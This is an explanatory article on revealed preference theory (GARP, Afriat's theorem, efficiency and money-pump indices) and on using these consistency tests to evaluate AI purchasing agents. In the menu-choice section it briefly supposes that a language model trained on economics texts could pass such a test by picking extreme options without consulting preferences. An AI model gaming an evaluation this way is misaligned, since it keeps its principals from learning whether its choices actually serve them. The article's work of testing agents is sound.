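# Testing whether an AI agent's choices across budgets and prices fit a single preference ordering

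## What it means for choices to fit one preference ordering

Economists use revealed preference theory to infer what a buyer prefers from what the buyer purchases at known prices. The theory includes a consistency test, which checks whether a single, unchanging ranking of the alternatives could have produced an entire record of prices and purchases. The test can be run without knowing the ranking. Economists developed it for households, and in the last few years researchers have begun to apply it to AI agents, which are AI systems that make choices on someone else's behalf, particularly those that spend money.

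An AI agent might buy coffee and tea for an office, which is its principal (the person or organisation it buys for). Each week it receives $50, checks the prices and places an order. The quantities it orders can change from week to week because prices change. But some patterns of orders could not come from any buyer with stable preferences, and a manager can find them in the invoices without knowing how much the office likes tea.

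### Bundles, budgets and orderings

A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good, that the agent chooses together, such as 1 kg of coffee and 2 kg of tea. Its cost is the sum of each good's price times its quantity, which economists write as p·x for prices p and bundle x. The budget set contains every bundle that the agent can afford at given prices with a given amount of money. An observation is one set of prices and the bundle that the agent chose at those prices. Most tests take the amount spent as the budget, assuming that the agent spends everything it receives.

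A preference ordering ranks all bundles and is both complete and transitive (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). Complete means that, of any two bundles, at least one ranks as high as the other, with ties allowed. Transitive means that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. A utility function expresses such a ranking in numbers, with higher numbers for better bundles. The definition does not refer to pleasure or to any process inside the buyer. A set of choices is rationalisable if, under some utility function, every observed choice was the best affordable bundle.

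Taken literally, that definition would let every record pass. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a constant utility function, which gives all bundles the same number, fits any data, since a buyer who is indifferent to everything can never choose wrongly. The theory therefore adds an assumption that more is better. A weak version called local non-satiation is enough. It requires that close to any bundle there is another that the buyer strictly prefers. This assumption can fail for a purchasing agent. In an office with one small cupboard, another kilo of coffee eventually becomes a nuisance, so a tester has to keep quantities below that point.

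### What one purchase reveals

In week 1, coffee costs $10 a kilo and tea costs $20. The agent spends $50 on 1 kg of coffee and 2 kg of tea, when it could have bought 2 kg of coffee and 1 kg of tea for $40. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) states that a consumer who chooses one bundle when another was available, for instance because the other was no more expensive, reveals a preference for the chosen bundle. The agent's $50 bundle is therefore directly revealed preferred to the $40 one. The preference is strict, because the remaining $10 would have bought a third kilo of coffee, and anyone who wants more coffee would prefer 3 kg of coffee and 1 kg of tea to 2 kg of coffee and 1 kg of tea.

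In week 2 the prices have swapped: coffee costs $20 and tea $10. The agent now buys 2 kg of coffee and 1 kg of tea, again for $50, although last week's bundle would have cost $40. By the same reasoning, the coffee-heavy bundle is strictly better than the tea-heavy one. No ordering can rank two bundles each above the other, so two invoices are enough to rule out every stable preference under which more is better. In both weeks, the agent bought more of the more expensive good even though the cheaper bundle was well within its budget.

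Suppose a second agent faces the same prices and buys 3 kg of coffee and 1 kg of tea in week 1, then 1 kg of coffee and 3 kg of tea in week 2. Its choices don't contradict each other, even though its orders changed more than the first agent's did. In each week, the bundle it bought in the other week would have cost $70, which was more than its budget, so it never chose one bundle over the other. A choice is evidence of a preference only over bundles the agent could have bought instead. A long record can therefore contain very little evidence if the agent could seldom afford one of its chosen bundles when it bought another.

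The inference also assumes that the ordering stays the same between observations. If half the coffee drinkers left the office between the two weeks, and the agent knew it, both of the first agent's orders might have been sensible. The test can therefore reject only the joint claim that one ordering exists and that it governed every choice in the record.

### The weak axiom and the strong axiom

Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. His article contained what is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, which Hendrik Houthakker generalised to the strong axiom in 1950. Demuynck and Hjertstrand recount that both men assumed the observer knows the consumer's entire demand function, meaning what the consumer would buy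 at every combination of prices and income. Nobody has such data, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat started instead from a finite list of observations. He found the exact condition the list must meet, which is slightly weaker than the strong axiom. Erwin Diewert in 1973 and Hal Varian in 1982 made Afriat's argument clearer and gave complete proofs. Varian also supplied a fast way to check the condition and named it the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, credits this work with giving empirical meaning to the economist's hypothesis of rationality.

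The weak axiom is a rule about pairs of bundles. If the agent chose bundle A when it could have afforded a different bundle B, it must never choose B when it could afford A. The first coffee buyer broke this rule in two weeks. Any buyer with a stable ordering and a single best bundle in each budget set will obey it. But a buyer can obey it without having an ordering, because an ordering has to be transitive and a rule about pairs doesn't guarantee transitivity.

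The strong axiom closes the gap by covering chains of choices. If A is directly revealed preferred to B, and B to C, then A is revealed preferred to C through the chain, even if the agent never faced a choice between them. The axiom forbids any chain, however long, that starts at one bundle, passes through different bundles and returns to the first. An example with a third good shows the difference. Suppose the office now wants cocoa as well, and the agent, still with $50 a week, places the three orders below.

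| Week | Price per kg: coffee, tea, cocoa | Cost of A (2 kg coffee, 1 kg tea) | Cost of B (2 kg tea, 1 kg cocoa) | Cost of C (1 kg coffee, 2 kg cocoa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20, $10, $20 | **$50, bought** | $40 | $60 |
| 2 | $20, $20, $10 | $60 | **$50, bought** | $40 |
| 3 | $10, $20, $20 | $40 | $60 | **$50, bought** |

No two of these weeks contradict each other, so the purchases satisfy the weak axiom. The agent preferred A to B in week 1, and when it bought B in week 2 it could not have afforded A. The same holds for B and C, and for C and A. But the three purchases together rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which violates the strong axiom.

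How much the longer chains matter depends first on the number of goods. Peters and Wakker (1996) review the history in *Cycle-preserving extension of demand functions to new commodities*. Samuelson showed that a demand function must satisfy the weak axiom to come from a preference ordering, and Ville in 1946 and Houthakker in 1950 showed that the strong axiom is both necessary and sufficient. Rose proved in 1958 that the weak axiom implies the strong one when there are two goods, but in 1960 Gale constructed a demand function for three goods that satisfies the weak axiom and violates the strong one. Samuelson had also asked whether it would be enough to rule out cycles up to some fixed length, which would have limited the number of observations needed to expose an inconsistent buyer. Shafer showed in 1977 that this is not enough for three goods, and Peters and Wakker extended the result to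 every larger number of goods.

A test of an agent's choices between two goods only needs to compare pairs of observations, but a test with three or more goods generally has to check chains of observations across the entire record. *Transitivity of preferences*, by Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, gives the conditions on prices and incomes under which choices can violate the strong axiom while satisfying the weak one. When those conditions don't hold, comparing pairs is enough even with three or more goods.

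The weak and strong axioms are also a little too strict about ties. An agent that is indifferent between two bundles of equal cost may take one on Monday and the other on Tuesday at the same prices. This violates both axioms, even though indifference explains it. Modern tests use GARP because it allows ties and rules out only those cycles in which the agent at some point turned down a strictly cheaper bundle.

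### Consistent does not mean good, selfish or numerate

An agent that spends its $50 on coffee every week, whatever tea costs, will never break any of these axioms. Its orders fit an ordering that ranks bundles only by kilos of coffee. If the office mostly drinks tea, the agent is consistent but hardly useful. Andrews (2026), who argues in *Revealed Rationality* for using such tests on AI systems, acknowledges that coherence "is not sufficient for good behavior", since a system can act on well-defined beliefs and a well-defined utility function that are both terrible. Andrews cites 2025 work by Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger language models (AI systems trained on text) largely satisfied the standard axioms for choice among gambles and sometimes had unappealing goals. Later stress tests found a good deal of remaining incoherence, so how coherent those models were is in dispute.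 Passing the test also doesn't identify an agent's objective, because many different utility functions can fit the same finite record of choices.

Consistency does not require self-interest either. The goods in a bundle can be anything the agent trades off, including a dollar for itself and a dollar for a stranger. A generous agent that gives more when giving costs it less can satisfy the axioms as fully as a selfish one. Researchers have run budget tests on language models using social and moral choices. In a purchasing agent, self-interest would be a defect, because the principal wants the agent's purchases to fit the principal's own preference ordering.

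Arithmetic is harder to separate from consistency. The first coffee buyer got every total right to the dollar and was still inconsistent, while the agent that buys only coffee needs a single division to pass. But bad arithmetic can also cause violations. An agent that misplaces a decimal point will misjudge what it can afford and may pass over a bundle it would otherwise have picked. The record of prices and quantities looks the same whether the agent had no ordering or had one and miscalculated. A tester who wants to distinguish the two has to design the test to do so, for instance by showing the agent the total cost of each bundle.

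### Why the question arises for AI agents

A household's inconsistent choices mostly affect the household itself, but an AI agent's affect the user it shops for. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, treat a language model that buys for a user as a case of the principal-agent problem, in which one party decides for another with imperfect information and perhaps different aims. The agent never observes the user's true preferences. It builds a stand-in for them from the prompt, the earlier conversation, past purchases and any demographic details it has, and the developer's design choices shape how it uses this information. To ask whether the agent serves the user's preferences, we have to assume that its choices express some preferences. If those choices form cycles, there is no single ordering to compare with the user's, and a counterparty who notices the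 cycles may be able to profit from them.

The principal cannot check this directly. A language model has no utility function that the principal can read, and what it says it prefers may not match what it goes on to buy. The principal therefore has to rely on the agent's choices, which are plentiful. Andrews observes that a tester can generate synthetic choice problems and check the responses against the axioms without correct answers, outcome data or human ratings, and that the large number of possible problems, a serious obstacle with human subjects, may be an advantage when each answer costs so little. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, draws a similar contrast between econometricians, who mostly have to use the data that markets and people produce, and reinforcement learning researchers, who train systems by trial and reward and can generate millions of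 runs of the behaviour under study at negligible extra cost.

Control over the questions also makes it easier to keep the preference ordering the same throughout the test. Household purchase records stretch over months in which tastes, incomes and family sizes change. A tester can put a hundred budgets to an AI agent in an afternoon, with the same instructions each time and no memory of earlier answers. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that batch, since an agent told to shop for a student and then for a hospital has no reason to rank bundles the same way. The model must also stay the same throughout the test. Reusens and colleagues cite evidence that a model update can substantially shift which products shopping agents buy, so a record that spans an update may combine choices from what the test should treat as two different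 agents.

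## Checking a set of choices with GARP and Afriat's theorem

Testing a record of purchases requires only the prices and the chosen bundle from each observation. If pₜ is the vector of prices in observation t and xₜ is the bundle the agent bought, then pₜ·xₛ is what bundle xₛ would have cost at prices pₜ. The bundle xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, and strictly so if pₜ·xₛ < pₜ·xₜ. GARP, as Dziewulski and colleagues state it, forbids any cycle of direct revealed preferences in which at least one step is strict.

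### The procedure, on three purchases

Suppose the office agent now has $15 a week to spend on coffee, tea and cocoa, all sold loose. Prices are in dollars per 100 g, and quantities are in units of 100 g.

| Week | Prices: coffee, tea, cocoa | Cost of A (4, 1, 3) | Cost of B (3, 4, 1) | Cost of C (1, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | **15, bought** | 14 | 19 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 19 | **15, bought** | 14 |
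| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 14 | 19 | **15, bought** |

The first step is to build this table. Each row shows what every chosen bundle would have cost at one week's prices. In week 1, for example, B would have cost 3×1 + 4×2 + 1×3 = $14.

Next, the tester goes along each row and marks every bundle that cost no more than the one the agent bought. Week 1 shows a preference for A over B, week 2 for B over C, and week 3 for C over A. All three preferences are strict because the bundle the agent passed over was a dollar cheaper each time. As with the earlier cocoa orders, no two weeks contradict each other, so a tester who compared only pairs of weeks would find nothing wrong.

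The third step extends the marks along chains. Warshall's algorithm, published in 1962, takes each bundle in turn as a possible middle link. If one bundle is marked as preferred to the link, and the link is marked as preferred to another bundle, the algorithm marks the first bundle as preferred to the last. With A as the link, C over A and A over B give C over B. In the same way, using B as the link gives A over C, and using C gives B over A. One pass through the links is enough if the program's outermost loop runs over them, but a program that puts them in an inner loop can miss long chains.

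Finally, for every mark, such as A over C, the tester checks for a strict reversal, meaning that A cost strictly less than C when the agent bought C. In week 3, the agent paid $15 for C when A cost $14, so the record violates GARP. No stable ordering under which more is better could have produced this record.

Rounding errors in a computer's sums can create or hide a violation, because GARP treats an exact tie differently from a saving of one cent. It is safer to do the sums in whole cents. Crawford and Tian (2026) note in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that dividing all of a week's prices by that week's budget leaves the result unchanged. A record can therefore mix small budgets with large ones, or dollars with euros.

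Warshall's algorithm has three nested loops, so its running time grows with the cube of the number of observations. A hundred observations take about a million steps, and ten thousand take about a trillion. In *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference*, Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma give a procedure whose running time grows only with the square. They also prove that no algorithm can take less than roughly n log n time for n observations. Their procedure draws an arrow from each chosen bundle to every other chosen bundle that the agent could have afforded instead. It then sorts the bundles into the largest possible groups in which arrows lead from any bundle to any other. Every cycle lies inside one group, and every arrow inside a group is part of some cycle, so the record satisfies GARP exactly when all the arrows inside groups are ties. In the example, A, B and C form a single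 group, and none of its arrows is a tie. When a long record fails, the tester can also use the groups to find which purchases to look at.

### Afriat's theorem

It is easy to see that an agent with a stable ordering must satisfy GARP. What Afriat proved is the converse, that GARP is all such an ordering implies about a finite record of purchases. In the version of Dziewulski and colleagues, the theorem states that the following are equivalent:

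1. Some locally non-satiated preference ordering rationalises the choices.
2. The choices satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every observation, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for all observations s and t.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the choices.

The conditions in statement 3 are the Afriat inequalities. The term pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is how much more bundle s would have cost than the bundle the agent bought in observation t. A tester can calculate it from the cost table by subtracting the bold entry from the entry for bundle s in the same row. According to *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019), Varian showed that uₜ can stand for the utility of the chosen bundle and λₜ for the marginal utility of income, the value to the agent of one more dollar. On that reading, a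 bundle that would have cost $4 more can be better than the chosen one by at most the value of $4, and a bundle that would have cost $1 less must be worse by at least the value of $1.

Echenique describes the inequalities as fitting the data to the first-order conditions for an optimum. If an agent has a smooth utility function and buys some of every good, the last dollar it spends on each good adds the same utility at its best affordable bundle. That amount is λₜ, so the slope of the utility function in each good is λₜ times the good's price. A concave function never rises above its tangent, and the Afriat inequalities are this condition applied to every pair of chosen bundles.

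The three purchases of A, B and C violate GARP, so Afriat's inequalities have no solution for them. The table gives u_B ≤ u_A − λ₁, u_C ≤ u_B − λ₂ and u_A ≤ u_C − λ₃. Adding the three leaves 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃), which is impossible because every λ must be positive.

Now let the agent buy a different bundle in week 3, D = (1, 1, 10), which also costs $15 at that week's prices.

| Week | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of D |
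|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **15, bought** | 14 | 33 |
| 2 | 19 | **15, bought** | 24 |
| 3 | 14 | 19 | **15, bought** |

The purchases reveal D over A and A over B, and therefore D over B. No purchase reveals the opposite preference, because the agent could not afford A or D in week 2, or D in week 1. GARP therefore holds, and the utility numbers 1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for D solve the Afriat inequalities with every multiplier equal to 1. Two of the six inequalities are tight, and the other four are slack. In week 1, B cost a dollar less than A, so its utility can be at most 1 − 1 = 0. In week 3, A cost a dollar less than D, so its utility can be at most 2 − 1 = 1.

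The inequalities are linear in the unknown numbers, so standard linear programming software can solve them or show that no solution exists. This method is an alternative to checking chains, and when the record passes, the solution also provides the numbers for a utility function.

### Why each statement implies the next

If an agent's choices follow a single locally non-satiated preference ordering, they satisfy GARP. Suppose the agent bought xₜ when xₛ was strictly cheaper. Then every bundle close enough to xₛ was also affordable, and by local non-satiation, one of those bundles is strictly better than xₛ. Since xₜ is at least as good as that bundle, xₜ is strictly better than xₛ. If xₛ cost exactly as much as xₜ, then xₜ is at least as good as xₛ. A cycle of these comparisons with a strict step would make some bundle strictly better than itself, which is impossible in an ordering.

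Deriving the Afriat inequalities from GARP is the hard part. Dziewulski and colleagues arrange the chosen bundles in levels, so that each bundle sits below every bundle revealed preferred to it, except those it is tied with. They then work down from the top, giving each top-level bundle utility 0 and multiplier 1. At each lower level, they set the utility low enough to respect the ceilings from the levels above. They then make each multiplier large enough that the new observation does not put too low a ceiling on the better bundles. Such a multiplier always exists because the agent could not afford any of the higher bundles when it bought the lower one. The proof uses GARP only for bundles on the same level. If the agent had bought one of them when another was strictly cheaper, the two would either sit on different levels or form a cycle that GARP forbids.

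In the record with D, D ranks highest and gets utility 0. A was a dollar cheaper than D in week 3, so it gets −1. B was a dollar cheaper than A in week 1, so it gets −2. Multipliers of 1 are large enough throughout. Adding 2 to every utility number keeps the solution valid and gives the one above.

From the inequalities to a utility function takes one formula. Each observation supplies a linear function of the bundle, uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ), and the utility of any bundle x is the smallest of these values. For c, t and k hundred grams of coffee, tea and cocoa, the utility is the smallest of

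- c + 2t + 3k − 14, from week 1
- 3c + t + 2k − 15, from week 2
- 2c + 3t + k − 13, from week 3.

For A the three values are 1, 4 and 1, so its utility is 1. For B they are 0, 0 and 6, and for D they are 19, 9 and 2, so their utilities are 0 and 2. Any bundle that costs $15 or less in week 1 makes the week 1 expression at most 1, so its utility is at most 1, which is A's utility. The same check works in weeks 2 and 3. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) describes this kind of function as the lower envelope of finitely many increasing functions of the same form as the week 1 expression, which makes it continuous, concave and strictly increasing. A strictly increasing utility function represents a locally non-satiated ordering, which is statement 1 again.

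The construction produces one of many utility functions that fit all three purchases. With every multiplier still equal to 1, utilities of 3, 0 and 6 for A, B and D also solve the inequalities, and the constants in the formula become −12, −15 and −9. The original function gives 400 g of tea with 300 g of cocoa a higher utility than 600 g of cocoa alone (−5 against −7), while the new one gives it a lower utility (−5 against −3). The office would have to observe more choices to learn which of the two bundles the agent prefers.

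The equivalence also means that a system that satisfies the axioms "cannot be rejected on rationality grounds by any further test of the same data", as Andrews points out. A tester who is still suspicious has to collect more choices or assume more about the preferences.

### Why concavity comes free

If an agent has a concave utility function, a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. Many reasonable preferences don't have this property. An office with one machine might want a week's supply of coffee or a week's supply of tea, but have little use for half of each. Statement 1 of the theorem allows such preferences and statement 4 does not, yet the two statements are equivalent. This is because an agent with a concave utility function could produce any finite record of choices that an agent who dislikes mixtures could produce. In Echenique's terms, the two hypotheses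 have the same empirical content.

An agent that cares only about the larger of its two quantities, coffee or tea, spends everything on the cheaper good. So does an agent that cares only about their total weight. When the prices are equal, the first agent buys only one good and the second doesn't mind which it gets, so the first agent's purchases still fit the second's preferences. The first agent's dislike of mixtures therefore never shows up in what it buys.

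Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, give the general reason. To contradict a liking for mixtures, a record would have to show two bundles that are each at least as good as the chosen one and a blend of them that is strictly worse. If the choices are consistent, any bundle at least as good as the chosen one must cost at least as much, since the choice shows that all cheaper bundles are worse. With fixed prices per unit, a blend of two such bundles also costs at least as much as the chosen one, so the purchase can't show that the blend is strictly worse. Quah and Tang show that the result holds even for infinitely many observations, and for any budgets where blending two bundles that cost at least the budget never gives one that costs less. The result can fail when sellers offer bulk discounts, which purchasing agents often encounter.

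However, choices that satisfy GARP may not fit a smooth utility function. Dziewulski and colleagues give the example of a consumer who buys the same bundle, containing some of both goods, at two different price ratios. These purchases satisfy GARP and the strong axiom, but any utility function that fits them must have a kink at that bundle. An agent that orders the same basket whatever the prices can therefore pass the test, but modeling it with a smooth utility function would be a mistake.

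### Why pairs are enough for two goods

Rose's result that a tester can check pairs of choices and skip the chains when there are only two goods also holds when ties are allowed. Dziewulski and colleagues note that, with two goods, GARP is equivalent to the pairwise rule that no bundle is revealed preferred to another that is strictly revealed preferred to it.

A drawing shows why this holds for a cycle of three choices. Coffee is on the horizontal axis and tea on the vertical axis, and each budget is a straight line through the chosen bundle. Suppose that A is revealed preferred to B, B to C and C to A, that no pair conflicts, and that there are no ties. B was affordable when the agent bought A, so A's line passes above B. A was not affordable when the agent bought B, so B's line passes below A. A's line is therefore above B's at both bundles, and since two straight lines cross at most once,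 it is also above B's everywhere between them. In the same way, B's line is above C's between B and C, and C's line is above A's between C and A. The middle of the three coffee quantities lies in all three stretches, so at that quantity A's line would be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's. This is impossible, so some pair must conflict.

With three goods the budgets are planes, and the argument fails because none of the three bundles has to lie between the other two. A's plane can be above B's along the whole line joining A and B, and still be either above or below it near C. In the example, the purchases of A, B and C conflict only as a cycle of three.

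### Goods that come in whole units

Afriat's theorem assumes that the agent can buy any fraction of a good. When it can't, its choices can violate GARP even if they are optimal. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with a budget of $3. Suppose that on Monday a sandwich costs $3 and a wrap costs $2, and the agent buys the sandwich. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys the wrap. Both times it bought the item that cost a dollar more, which violates GARP. But if the agent can only buy whole items and cares only about how many it gets, both choices were optimal. It could afford only one item each day, and the dollar saved by choosing the cheaper one wouldn't have bought another.

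The problem arises when leftover money has no use. Dziewulski and colleagues recount Polisson and Quah's (2013) result that GARP becomes a valid test again if the agent can spend leftover money on something divisible that it values, even if the tester never sees those purchases. For a purchasing agent, the obvious candidate is money returned to the principal. If the instructions say that unspent money goes back to the principal and is worth having, then overpaying for an equally good item is a loss, and the tester can count it as a violation.

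### Choosing from a menu

Many of an agent's decisions involve no quantities, such as booking one flight or picking one supplier from a list, and the options may differ in ways that no price captures. Marcel Richter's 1966 congruence axiom tests such choices without prices. An option is revealed preferred to every other option on a menu from which the agent chose it, and strictly preferred to those on the menu that the agent did not choose. As with GARP, no cycle may contain a strict step. Dziewulski and colleagues report that choices meet this condition if and only if there is a complete and transitive ordering whose best options on each menu are exactly the ones the agent chose, whatever the options are.

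Richter's version lets the agent choose several options from one menu to declare a tie. Most testers ask for a single pick and must then decide whether it shows a strict preference. On a menu, there is no leftover money to show that it does. If a pick shows only that the option was at least as good as the rest, indifference to everything again fits any record, and no agent can fail the test. The tester can avoid this by letting the agent name all the options it finds equally good or by treating every pick as a strict preference.

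If each pick is strictly preferred to the other options on its menu, the tester can draw an arrow from the pick to each of those options, do this for all the menus, and look for a cycle. If there is no cycle, the tester can list the options so that every arrow points down, and that list is an ordering that explains every choice. The grouping procedure for purchases also finds the cycles here.

When the options are themselves bundles of goods, the tester can infer strict preferences by assuming that more is better. *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) took this approach because many of its participants had trouble with the arithmetic of a budget. The researchers gave children and students 11 lists, each with three to seven combinations of bags of crisps and boxes of juice. The participants circled one combination on each list and received their choice from one list picked afterwards.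 In one of the paper's illustrations, someone picks (3, 2) from a list that includes (2, 4), and picks (2, 3) from another list that includes (4, 2). The first choice puts (3, 2) above (2, 3), because (2, 4) contains everything in (2, 3) and more. The second likewise puts (2, 3) above (3, 2), because (4, 2) contains more than (3, 2). The two choices contradict each other even though neither picked combination appeared on the other list.

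About a quarter of the seven-year-olds made choices with no GARP violations, compared with 62% of the eleven-year-olds and 65% of the undergraduates. Harbaugh and colleagues had first used economics graduate students and faculty as the adult comparison group. Most of them picked combinations at the ends of the lists, and explained afterwards that they knew this would satisfy GARP. So someone who knows the test can pass it without consulting their preferences, and a language model trained on economics texts might do the same.

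The independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding a third option should not reverse the choice between two others, is a special case of the menu test. An agent that picks a morning flight over a noon flight can switch to an evening flight when one is added without breaking this rule. If it switches to the noon flight instead, the record contains morning over noon and noon over morning, which is a cycle of length two.

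The rule alone misses some inconsistencies. Suppose the tester offers only pairs of flights, and the agent picks morning over noon, noon over evening and evening over morning. These choices form a cycle, but they don't break the rule because the tester never added an option to a menu. The tester can expose the conflict by also offering all three flights together. Whichever flight the agent then picks, it has already rejected that flight for one of the others in a pair, so its choices from those two menus directly contradict each other.

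An agent can also break the rule by following instructions. Suppose its principal has told it never to book the most expensive flight, and the agent would otherwise prefer noon. Offered a morning flight at $100 and a noon flight at $150, it books the morning flight. When an evening flight at $200 is added, noon is no longer the most expensive, so the agent books it. No ordering of the three flights can explain both bookings, because the instruction depends on which other flights are offered. The tester should check what the principal asked for before treating such a reversal as a fault in the agent.

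## Measuring how far choices fall short

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, and most people fail over a long series of choices. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) examined the choices of 154 people who divided a budget among three assets at widely varying prices, and only 20 satisfied GARP exactly. The test doesn't distinguish an agent that slipped once by a few cents from one that chooses at random, so economists have devised indices that measure how badly an agent fails. Some indices measure money, some count choices, and some do both.

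The purchases of A, B and C in the previous section are a convenient test case. The agent spent $15 each week. It bought A when B cost $14, B when C cost $14, and C when A cost $14.

### Shrinking the budgets

Most studies report the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat introduced in 1973. To compute it, the tester ignores comparisons with bundles that cost nearly as much as the one the agent bought. For a fraction e between 0 and 1, buying xₜ reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ only if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e pₜ·xₜ, and a strict preference only if pₜ·xₛ < e pₜ·xₜ. The rest of GARP stays the same. Lowering e can only remove comparisons, so a record that passes at one value of e also passes at every lower value. The CCEI is the value of e above which the record fails, or 1 if it never fails.

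In the example, a fraction of 0.95 reduces each $15 budget to $14.25. The $14 bundles are still affordable, so the cycle remains. At 0.9, each budget is $13.50, which is too little to buy those bundles, so no comparisons are left. The cycle stops being a violation at 14/15, or about 0.933, where each budget is exactly $14 and all three comparisons become ties.

A computer finds the CCEI by binary search. The record passes at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 but fails at 0.9375, so the computer next tries the midpoint between 0.875 and 0.9375. Each check halves the remaining gap, so ten checks locate the CCEI to within a thousandth. If the CCEI isn't 1, it equals one of the cost ratios in the table, so the tester can also find the exact value by searching those ratios.

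*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) explains that Afriat's theorem also holds for shrunken budgets. A record passes at e exactly when some continuous, strictly increasing utility function makes each chosen bundle at least as good as every bundle that cost at most e times as much. So if an agent has a CCEI of 0.95, some stable ordering ranks each bundle it chose at least as high as every bundle that was more than 5% cheaper.

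The CCEI depends only on the cycle of contradictory choices that is hardest to break, so it doesn't measure how often an agent contradicts itself. A cycle breaks at its weakest step, the one where the agent could have saved the smallest share of its spending. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, cites Opatrny's 2018 finding that a single observation is often responsible for a low score.

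In 1990 Varian proposed giving each observation its own fraction, so that the tester shrinks only the budgets that need it. In the example, shrinking one budget is enough. If week 1's fraction is just below 14/15 and the other two stay at 1, the preference for A over B disappears and the cycle breaks. At exactly 14/15, A and B would be tied, and the tie would still form a violation with the two strict preferences from the other weeks. The average of the three fractions is therefore about 44/45, or 0.978.

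Averaging is only one way to combine the fractions, and the result depends on the method. An average also makes one serious lapse look minor in a long record. Finding the best set of fractions is harder than finding a single one, because the tester has to decide which observations to adjust. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, notes that in 2023 Demuynck and Rehbeck turned this problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software usually solves quickly. They did the same for the two indices described next.

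### Dropping choices or comparisons

The Houtman–Maks index, from 1985, is the largest share of observations that together satisfy GARP. In the example, the three weeks together violate GARP but any two satisfy it, so the index is 2/3.

Engle-Warnick and Mishagina (2016), in *Insensitivity to Prices in a Dictator Game*, report that finding the largest consistent subset of choices is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every long record. They use an approximate method that repeatedly removes the choice involved in the most violations. In one of their illustrations, one of four choices contradicts two others, and removing it leaves three consistent choices.

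A Houtman–Maks score is easy to explain to a principal, but it treats a one-cent mistake and a $1,000 mistake alike. It also may not identify the faulty purchase, since any of the three weeks in the example could be dropped. But it doesn't need budgets, which is why *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses it. The CCEI shrinks every budget towards a fixed point, normally the empty basket, and assumes that more is better, neither of which makes sense for an agent picking a flight from a menu.

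Dean and Martin (2016), in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*, keep all the observations and drop individual comparisons. Dropping the preference for xₜ over xₛ costs pₜ·(xₜ − xₛ), the amount the agent would have saved by choosing xₛ. Their minimum cost index is the smallest total cost of breaking every cycle, divided by total spending. In the example, dropping any one of the three $1 comparisons breaks the cycle, so the index is 1/45, or about 2.2%. Unlike with the CCEI, a higher number is worse.

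The minimum cost index rises with both the number and the size of the violations. But it is calculated by breaking each cycle at the lowest possible cost, so a large mistake adds little to the index if a small one completes the cycle. The index is also computationally hard to calculate. Dean and Martin do so by converting the task into a covering problem that operations researchers have studied at length.

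### The money pump

Suppose a trader knows what the agent will order over the three weeks, and starts with one bundle A in its stockroom.

1. In week 1 the trader sells A to the agent for $15, the market price, and buys B on the market for $14.
2. In week 2 it sells B to the agent for $15 and buys C for $14.
3. In week 3 it sells C to the agent for $15 and buys A for $14.

The trader has bundle A again and is $3 richer. The agent received every bundle it chose and never paid more than the market price. However, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference with optimal transport* that the buyer in such trades could have kept the money by making the same purchases in a different order. Here the agent could have bought B, C and A, in that order, for $42.

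Kader describes a second version, in which the trader sells upgrades. An agent that buys A for $15 when B costs $14 values the upgrade from B to A at at least $1. By the same reasoning, it would pay $1 to trade C for B and $1 to trade A for C. If it starts with A and makes all three trades, it ends up with A again and has paid $3.

*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) turns this argument into an index. For each cycle that violates GARP, the money pump index is the total savings the agent passed up divided by the agent's total spending in the cycle. The example contains one such cycle, so the index is 3/45, or about 6.7%.

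For this to work, the agent must buy from the trader rather than directly from the market, the trader must be able to buy at the agent's prices without fees, and the goods must keep for a week. To earn more than $3, the trader also needs the prices to return and the agent to repeat its choices. A person might notice the pattern and stop, but an agent with no memory of its past orders can't. Its principal could still catch the pattern by reading the invoices. The index therefore measures what a trader could extract under these conditions, and the agent may actually lose nothing.

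Lanier and colleagues show that a trader who knows only how often each price and each bundle occurs can, in the long run, earn as much per period as one who foresees every order, if prices and purchases keep following the same random pattern. The trader still depends on the agent not changing its behaviour.

Even a consistent agent can lose money to the timing trade. Polisson and Quah give the example of a consumer who buys one unit of each of two goods when both cost $1, and two units of each when both cost $2. These purchases satisfy GARP, but swapping the quantities would save $2 of the $10 spent. Polisson and Quah don't consider this irrational, since the larger purchase might be for a holiday. The money pump index excludes this case because it counts only cycles that violate GARP. The upgrade trade wouldn't work on this consumer either, because a buyer with a stable ordering never pays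 for a series of trades that ends with the bundle they started with.

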